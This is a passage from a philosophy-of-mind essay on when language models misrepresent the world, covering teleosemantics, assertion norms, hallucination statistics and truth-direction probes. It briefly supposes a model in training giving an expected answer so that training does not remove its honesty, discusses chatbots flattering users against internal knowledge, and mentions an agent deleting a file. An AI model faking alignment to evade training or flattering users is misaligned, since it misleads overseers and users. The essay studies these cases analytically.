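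Löhr adds that responsibility for a product differs from responsibility for each thing it says. He imagines a future version of Amazon's assistant Alexa that keeps learning after the sale and comes with a manual warning buyers to expect mistakes. If it falsely says the sun is shining, Amazon hasn't made a false statement to the user. If it promises to buy something and forgets, Amazon can check whether the program works but may be unable to say what went wrong. Löhr concludes that there is a *speech act responsibility gap*, because the user is owed an apology and nobody is in a position to give it. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025) argue that an apology from the chatbot can't fill such a gap, because a serious apology requires linguistic and moral agency that chatbots lack.

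The Alexa example depends heavily on the manual. A company that offers a chatbot as a reliable source of facts has less excuse. Löhr also thinks we must either extend the notion of responsibility to chatbots or admit we have no words for what they do. But if sentences can be meaningful without anyone asserting them, we can say that the chatbot output a false sentence.

*The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow et al., 2025) follows Brandom in treating assertion as an action, and concludes that only moral agents can give reasons. A machine's outputs would then justify a belief only if people accepted responsibility for them. That may be true of testimony, where one person takes another's word for something, but it isn't true of evidence in general. A thermometer with a good record can justify a belief about the temperature although it can't vouch for anything, and a chatbot with a good record might likewise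 justify beliefs about capital cities.

### Whether selection can explain truth

These disputes about assertion do not directly concern a model's internal states. In *Evolving Enactivism*, Hutto and Myin make a more basic objection, which applies to frogs as much as to language models. They accept that selection can direct an organism at things in the world, such as flies, but deny that this directedness, which they call *Ur-intentionality*, involves content. They argue that we can fully explain what such organisms do without calling their states true or false, and that the norms of biological function are not the norms of representing things as being a certain way. In their view, norms of representation arise only in social practices such as language, where people hold themselves to standards beyond themselves.

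This account may seem circular, because taking part in social practices already requires a mind. Hutto and Myin answer that it requires only a mind without content. Others object that if functions can't produce content, social practices can't either. Hutto and Myin reply that a social account can draw on anthropology and developmental psychology as well as biology. This gives them more facts to work with, but it doesn't yet explain how a practice turns directedness into something that can be true or false, and they describe their own account as a sketch.

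Mann and Pain defend teleosemantics by separating two demands that Hutto and Myin treat as one. The first is that a representation must be able to be true or false. Mann and Pain agree that adding a function to a correlation doesn't meet this demand. A tree's rings correlate with its age, but they can't be wrong about it, although someone can misread them. Mann and Pain argue that Millikan's theory starts from a rule instead of a correlation. Signals must follow this rule if a producer and a consumer adapted to each other are to succeed, as with bees' dances.

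This allows for truth by luck as well as for error. If a cell in a frog's eye misfires when a fly happens to be there, the signal is true even though the mechanism didn't work properly, so truth on this account is not the same as proper functioning.

The second demand is that a representation must present its object in a particular way. Someone can believe that Mark Twain wrote *Huckleberry Finn* without believing that Samuel Clemens did. Selection doesn't seem to distinguish between two ways of presenting the same thing, because whatever helps a frog catch the thing presented one way also helps it catch the thing presented the other way. Mann and Pain reply that a theory of content needn't meet this demand, and that Millikan explains such cases without appealing to ways of presenting things. A language model could similarly have two separate states about Twain and fail to connect them.

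Without the second demand, the dispute may be only about wording. As Mann and Pain note, Hutto and Myin presumably agree with Millikan about how the frog's eye and tongue work together, and they also ground the norms of Ur-intentionality in functions. Millikan describes a false signal where Hutto and Myin describe a failure of contentless directedness.

Mann and Pain's reply doesn't automatically protect the argument about language models, because Coelho Mollo and Millière's two conditions look like the combination of correlation and function that Mann and Pain don't try to defend. To use the reply, one would have to describe a model's earlier layers as producers and its later layers as consumers. That seems reasonable, since training adjusts all the layers together and each comes to depend on what the others do. But the consumer's success must also depend on the world. If the later layers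 succeed whenever a judge approves of the output, they need signals about the judge.

### Two kinds of content or one dispute

Leighton thinks much of this disagreement comes from the choice of framework. Theorists mostly agree that people can challenge and correct a model's outputs and draw conclusions from them. They disagree about what else "genuine" participation in language requires, such as intentions, causal links or functions. He therefore prefers to ask in what sense, and for what purpose, a model participates. He uses Huw Price's distinction between *i-representation*, which depends on a sentence's role in reasoning, and *e-representation*, which depends on tracking the environment, as a fuel gauge does. He thinks model outputs are clearly i-representations, but that whether they are also about the world depends on the framework.

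This works well for the word "participate", which has no single use that settles the matter, but less well for error. On Leighton's minimal account, a sentence is about the world if people are entitled to treat it that way in a practice that lets observations and failed actions overturn it, and it misrepresents the world when that entitlement is defeated. Suppose the chatbot correctly answers "Canberra", and the user then produces a convincing forgery of a government page that names Melbourne. The forgery defeats the entitlement, but the answer is still true. A false answer can also go unchallenged forever. One could reply that what matters is whether the practice *would* overturn the answer if people had all the evidence, but then the facts about Australia, through that evidence, separate true answers from false ones.

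Accounts based on functions and accounts based on norms mostly explain different things. Functions explain why a system succeeds or fails at a task, and they apply even to internal states that nobody knows about. Norms of assertion explain who may rely on a claim, who must defend it and who must withdraw it. Butlin and Viebahn need both because they think a sentence can have the function of describing Australia even if nobody has asserted it.

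A real conflict remains with those who hold that practice comes first. Fenoglio, following Brandom, argues that representation depends on giving and assessing reasons, so an internal model of the world, however rich, is only another artefact for people to interpret. This is hard to accept for the honeybee, whose dance can send others to the wrong place without anyone giving reasons. It is also hard to accept for an agent that works overnight and deletes an important file because one of its states marked the file as unused. That state seems to have been wrong before anyone read the log. Showing that this was only a failure and not an inaccuracy would take a further argument. Hutto and Myin's best candidate is the demand about ways of presenting things, but a state doesn't obviously have to meet that demand to be inaccurate.

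Misrepresentation therefore seems to require only being wrong in the second sense, as long as the function concerns the world. The norm-based accounts give a good reason to deny that the chatbot broke its word to the user about Australia's capital, but they don't show that the internal state that produced the answer "Sydney" was accurate or had no content.

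## Which errors of a language model are misrepresentations

People call almost any false output of a chatbot a mistake or a *hallucination*. But a false sentence need not come from a false internal state, and a true one can come from a state that is wrong. Five cases bring out most of the disagreements between the accounts of content:

- *Base model's citation.* A model with only pre-training continues an essay by claiming that a certain historian published an article on Roman harbours in 2014. There is no such article.
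- *Tuned model's citation.* A preference-tuned chatbot makes the same claim to a student who wants sources.
- *Flattery.* A chatbot has an internal state that marks Canberra as the capital of Australia, but it agrees with a user who says Sydney.
- *Story.* A chatbot writes a story in which Sydney is the capital.
- *Lucky guess.* A chatbot with no information about someone's birthday says it is 4 March, and it is.

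In the table, the two accounts based on function apply to the model's internal states, the public-language account applies to the sentence, and the norm-based account applies to what the model did.

| Case | Selected effects | Deployment functions | Public language | Norms of assertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model's citation | Usually no error | Error if people use the model for facts | False | No breach |
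| Tuned model's citation | Error if tuning selected for real articles | Error | False | No breach, or a partial one |
| Flattery | The state about the capital is accurate | Accurate state, but the chatbot fails at its job | False | A lie, if the chatbot can assert |
| Story | No error | No error | Literally false | No breach |
| Lucky guess | No error, but nothing tracked the birthday | Right answer from a process that failed | True | A breach, if the chatbot can assert |

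### The invented citation before tuning

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) defines a hallucination as a plausible falsehood. In one example, three chatbots were asked for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, and each gave a different wrong title. Kalai and his co-authors argue that pre-training would lead to such errors even if every sentence in the training text were true.

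Their proof connects writing statements with judging them. Take a mixture of statements, half of them true and half of them errors picked at random, and say that a model "accepts" a statement if it gives it more than a certain probability. A model that judges badly in this sense must also write errors:

writing error ≥ 2 × (judging error) − V/E − δ

Here V is the largest number of valid replies to any question and E is the smallest number of possible wrong ones. δ is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the statements it accepts and how often those statements occur in the text. For birthdays, the argument might go like this:

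1. Suppose that for 20% of people, the training text gives no clue to the birthday, and that the model knows the rest.
2. For those 20%, the model can't tell the true date from the others, so it gives each date a probability of 1/365. This is below the threshold, which is 1/364, so it rejects them all.
3. It is then right about the false dates and wrong about the true ones, which is an error rate of 50% for these people and 10% overall.
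4. V/E is 2/364, or about 0.5%, because both the right date and "I don't know" are valid.
5. If δ is close to zero, the model will write a wrong birthday at least 19.5% of the time.

A model that always wrote "I don't know" would make no errors, but δ, the gap between its probabilities and those of the training text, would be large, because people rarely write that. Pre-training tends to remove such a gap, since rescaling the probabilities in question would lower the model's loss. Kalai and colleagues also show how to estimate the share of unlearnable facts. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, a base model should get at least about 20% wrong.

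A model that invents a birthday does not fully meet the standard of pre-training. In error-free text the false date never follows the person's name, so a model that matched the text perfectly would give that date a probability of zero. But no learner could work this out from the text it has, and the best it can do is spread the probability evenly across the possible dates. A state that does this isn't wrong about the birthday. The falsehood arises when the software picks one date at random and that date appears in the output as an unqualified statement.

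On a selected-effects account, the base model's citation usually involves no error, because the model may only have a state for the kind of title such a historian might have published, and that state can be accurate. The citation would be a misrepresentation if some state marked this particular article as real and pre-training had selected that state for tracking real articles.

Invented citations also need a further explanation, because Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, found no statistical reason for pre-training to cause hallucinations about facts that tend to appear more than once, among which they count references to publications. The model may instead store titles badly. Hallucination can also result from strong associations, which, according to *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), can override what the prompt supports. For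 example, if an essay in the prompt credits an idea about harbours to an obscure historian, the model might credit it to a famous one whose name often appears near the word "harbours". The state behind this error is wrong if the states of a base model represent who wrote what, but accurate if they represent which words appear together.

Williams's account of deployment functions doesn't depend on how this dispute turns out. On this account, the same output from a base model is an error if a library uses the model to find sources, but not if a designer uses it to fill a page with realistic text.

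### The invented citation after tuning

Tuning is supposed to reduce hallucinations, and Kalai and colleagues accept that it reduces some, such as common misconceptions. They think others remain because of how developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". If a model has a probability c of being right, guessing earns c points on average and "I don't know" earns none, so guessing improves the expected score even when the model is unlikely to be right, as with a person's birthday. Of ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

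They propose that each question should state a confidence threshold t and that a wrong answer should cost t/(1 − t) points. The expected score from answering is then

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only if c is greater than t. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer costs 9 points, so a model that is 50% sure can expect to lose 4 points by answering. Access to a search engine doesn't remove the problem, because right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing.

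Right-or-wrong grading makes the facts the standard, rather than plausibility, as long as the answer key is right. A model trained this way can therefore still misrepresent something when it guesses. If it invents an article, it gets no credit, because the article doesn't exist. The grading fails to discourage guessing, which explains why a model outputs a claim that its internal states support only weakly, but the claim still has the same correctness condition.

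It is harder to tell whether tuning selected for citing real articles. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that a model prone to hallucinations can still have states about the world, but only in domains where preference tuning emphasised accuracy. If the judges looked up every reference, they would have selected for states that track which articles exist. If they only glanced at the references, they would have selected for states that track whether a citation has a suitable author, a sensible title and a well-known journal. Such a state is accurate about the invented article, which does have these features. On the selected-effects account, whether the model misrepresents therefore depends on how the judges checked references, which users rarely know. On the deployment account the answer is simpler, because the student wants articles that exist.

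### The right answer inside and the wrong one outside

The flattery case assumes that a model can carry the right answer internally while outputting a wrong one. Much of the evidence for this comes from linear probes for truth, which find a direction in the activations that separates true statements from false ones. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) credits Azaria and Mitchell and Burns and colleagues with first showing, in 2023, that activations carry information about whether a statement is true. Marks and Tegmark then changed whether models classified statements as true or false by intervening on such a direction. In 2024 Levinstein and Herrmann objected that probes fail on negated and reworded statements.

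More recent work partly explains the trouble with negation. Researchers often measure a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a score of 0 means that the probe ranks every false statement above every true one. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that, from the fourth layer on, probes trained on plain statements were nearly perfect on other plain statements. But on negated statements they scored about 0 in layers 4 to 10, and did well only in the middle layers. Perhaps the early layers register only that "Paris", "capital" and "France" go together, as they do even in "Paris is not the capital of France".

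Studies of other kinds of transfer have produced conflicting results. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes trained on different tasks have little in common and often fail on other tasks. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes trained on simple factual statements did better on exam questions than probes trained on the exam questions themselves. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness* found that, on medical questions, a change of style reduced probe performance only a little, while negation and a change of source reduced it considerably.

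In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue that models have both general and specialised truth directions, so a probe's failure to transfer doesn't show that no general direction exists. They mainly studied Llama-3.3-70B, using definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical statements. A probe trained on any one of these types worked well on the others.

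They then tested flattery by asking the model science and mathematics questions twice. The second time, they added an invented biography of the user, such as someone with a PhD in mathematics, and the answer this user favoured. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted the reply as a lie. Probes trained on the five types scored only about 0.55 on these lies, but a probe trained on all the data together did well.

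In a flattering reply, the states that ordinary truth probes read don't reliably mark the answer as false. The combined probe shows that the activations still distinguish a switched answer from a kept one. However, the paired examples also differ in which answer the user favoured, so this probe might be detecting a conflict with the user. "Lie" here means a departure from the model's first answer, which could itself have been wrong. The study gives some evidence that a model's activations register flattery, but weaker evidence that they retain the right answer.

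Tuning seems to have widened the gap. Probes trained on factual, logical, definitional and fictional statements scored 0.74 on flattery in the base versions of two Llama models, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. Ying and colleagues suggest this may help explain why tuned models flatter more.

They also intervened on the directions, using a smaller Llama model and 1,024 factual questions. The specialised directions raised the log-probability of the right answer, relative to a wrong one of the same kind, by 0.05 on average, which improves the odds by about 5%. The general direction lowered it by 0.07. The interventions changed little where the model had initially favoured the wrong answer. So although the general direction carries information about truth, nothing in this experiment suggests that the model uses it to answer truthfully. Harding's criteria for representation require both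 information and use. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether models tag claims as true or false and use the tag to choose their output. These results are evidence against a single tag that serves every topic.

Goldstein and Levinstein also offer two ways to understand a model whose answers change with the prompt. The model may have stable beliefs and a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and so sometimes lie. Or each conversation may produce a separate agent with its own beliefs, in which case the agent that says "Sydney" to the flattered user may be mistaken. If the model is lying, its internal state is accurate and only its sentence is false, whereas a mistaken agent's internal state is also wrong. The low scores on flattery fit the second reading slightly better, although the combined probe's success fits the first.

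### What a probe for truth tracks

A probe that sorted every statement correctly might still be tracking what people would *say* is true. Researchers can only label statements they know to be true or false, and informed people would agree with nearly all of the labels. "True" and "accepted by informed people" therefore fit the labels equally well.

Two of Ying's types suggest that the probes detect acceptance. "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" is labelled true in the data, although Frodo never existed, and probes trained on facts about the world still classify such sentences well. The sentence could be short for a true claim about a novel. It is harder to explain the ethical statements this way, because they are labelled positive if they describe conduct that people generally recognise as ethical, such as telling a jury the correct information.

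The researchers also paired true and false statements with an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest person. They counted the true statements as lies because those break the instruction. With this labelling, a probe that tracked literal truth should score near 0, and one that tracked what the user expected should score near 1. The probes trained on the five types scored about 0.55, so they tracked neither reliably under this instruction.

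A better test would use statements on which opinion and fact differ, such as popular misconceptions. A sceptic could still say that the probe was tracking expert opinion. Results on statements about events after the end of training would be harder to explain away. If a probe separated the true ones from the false ones more accurately than the best human forecasts of the time, it could hardly be tracking what people thought.

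A model's written reasoning could be another kind of evidence. Suppose a model in training considers giving the expected answer instead of the one it takes to be right, and writes that doing so would keep training from removing its honesty. It appears to reject the idea but still gives the expected answer.

This case resembles flattery, with a grader in the user's place. If the written reasoning accurately reflects the model's internal states, one state concerns the question and another the answer that will earn the reward, and both may be accurate. But the written reasoning is also output, and in it the model seems to reject the only reason it gave for switching answers, so the text doesn't show what caused the final answer. The answer the model treated as right could also be wrong.

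### Stories and lucky guesses

Kalai and colleagues say that tuning should stop models from outputting confident falsehoods, except in fiction. The accounts of content mostly support this exception. In a story, "Sydney is the capital of Australia" keeps its literal truth condition and is false, but nobody asserts it. Training that rewards good stories wouldn't select for states that match Australia, and the people who asked for the story wanted something other than accuracy.

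A model writing fiction can still misrepresent the story itself. Suppose the detective is left-handed in the first chapter, but a state in the model marks her as right-handed when it writes the third. That state is wrong about the story, much as a state of Othello-GPT can be wrong about the board. In role-play, a model can similarly misrepresent the conversation. A chatbot playing a dishonest salesman may output many false sentences without any state being wrong, but if the user stops playing and asks a serious question, a state that still marks the conversation as a game is wrong.

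Ruyant would extend the exemption much further, because he regards every conversation with a chatbot as a fiction about how an appropriate conversation would go. On his view, the tuned model's citation is no more a defect than the story. But his view does not explain a difference between the two. Graders penalise false answers to factual questions but not false sentences in stories, so a model does best if it tracks which one it is producing.

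The accounts divide in the opposite way over the lucky guess, because the sentence is true and only the way the chatbot arrived at it is faulty. If the chatbot picked 4 March at random, none of its states was wrong about the birthday, because none marked any date as the right one. Norms of assertion are stricter. A speaker who guesses breaks a norm even if the guess is correct, as the doctor does who guesses a diagnosis correctly, but this applies to the chatbot only if it can make assertions. Right-or-wrong grading gives the lucky guess the same score as a well-founded answer.

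A model can also answer correctly despite a misrepresentation. Goldstein and Levinstein describe research that traced how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku combines separately stored facts to answer a question. Suppose a model is asked which currency Salzburg uses, and an intermediate state places Salzburg in Germany. The model will correctly answer "the euro", because Austria uses the euro too. On an account that gives the intermediate state the function of tracking countries, the state has misrepresented Salzburg. The answer alone would not reveal this, but asking the model which country Salzburg is in might.

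### Which part of an agent is wrong

The errors discussed so far belong either to a model's state or to a sentence it produces. Many current systems also contain search tools, stored notes and programs that plan and run several steps. In their 2026 blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière ask what bears content in such a system. It could be the base model, a planning module, the temporary state of the whole system, or a loop of tool use over time.

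Suppose an assistant noted in March that a woman directs a museum, and she leaves the job in June. In July a user asks who the director is, and the assistant reads its note and gives her name. The answer is false, and so is the note if we read it as a claim about the present. But the model's internal state may represent only that the note names her as director, which is accurate.

The accounts differ on where the error lies. A selected-effects theorist looks at the history of each part. The model's states have selected functions because of its long training, but if a programmer added the memory file last week and never tested it, the file has no selected function, although the sentence in it has its English meaning. On Williams's account, the file's deployment function is to carry current information, and it has failed to do so. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a theory for such systems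 may have to be modular, so that different parts can get their content from different histories and roles.

They also say that a good theory should predict what happens when we intervene, which gives a practical test. If correcting the note corrects the answer, while altering the model's own state for the museum changes nothing, the file is the best candidate for the vehicle of the error. If the assistant checks its notes against what the model learned in training, both interventions may matter, and it makes more sense to say that the system as a whole was wrong. The answer may differ from one error to another, even for the same assistant.

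### Errors by whose standard

Another complication, suggested by Coelho Mollo and Millière, is that the content of a model's states may not match human concepts, because models learn differently from people and different things count as success for them. A state might track a feature of the world for which people have no word.

The state behind an invented citation might be an example. Suppose it becomes active whenever an author, a topic and a journal fit together in a certain way, as they usually do for real articles and rarely for invented ones. If the state represents only this kind of fit, it was right about the article on Roman harbours, although we would naturally call it the model's "real article" state and say it was wrong. The sentence it led to is still false and no more useful to the student.

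Probes are badly suited to finding such states because researchers have to supply the labels, and so find only categories they already have. Goldstein and Levinstein mention sparse autoencoders, which avoid this problem by splitting a model's activations into many features without using labels. Applied to Claude 3 Sonnet, this method produced thousands of features that people could interpret. But people still have to decide what each feature stands for, and features that fit human concepts are easier to recognise.

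We can't explain away every error by assigning the state a non-human content. If we could always choose a content that made the state correct, the disjunction problem would return, and the state could never be wrong. A proposed content has to explain why the state succeeded in training and predict how it will behave in new cases. For the citation state, researchers could test real articles with unlikely combinations of author and journal, and invented articles with likely combinations. If the state responded to the invented articles and not to the real ones, "fit" would be the better description of its content. The state would still be wrong if it became active for an author and a journal that don't fit together.
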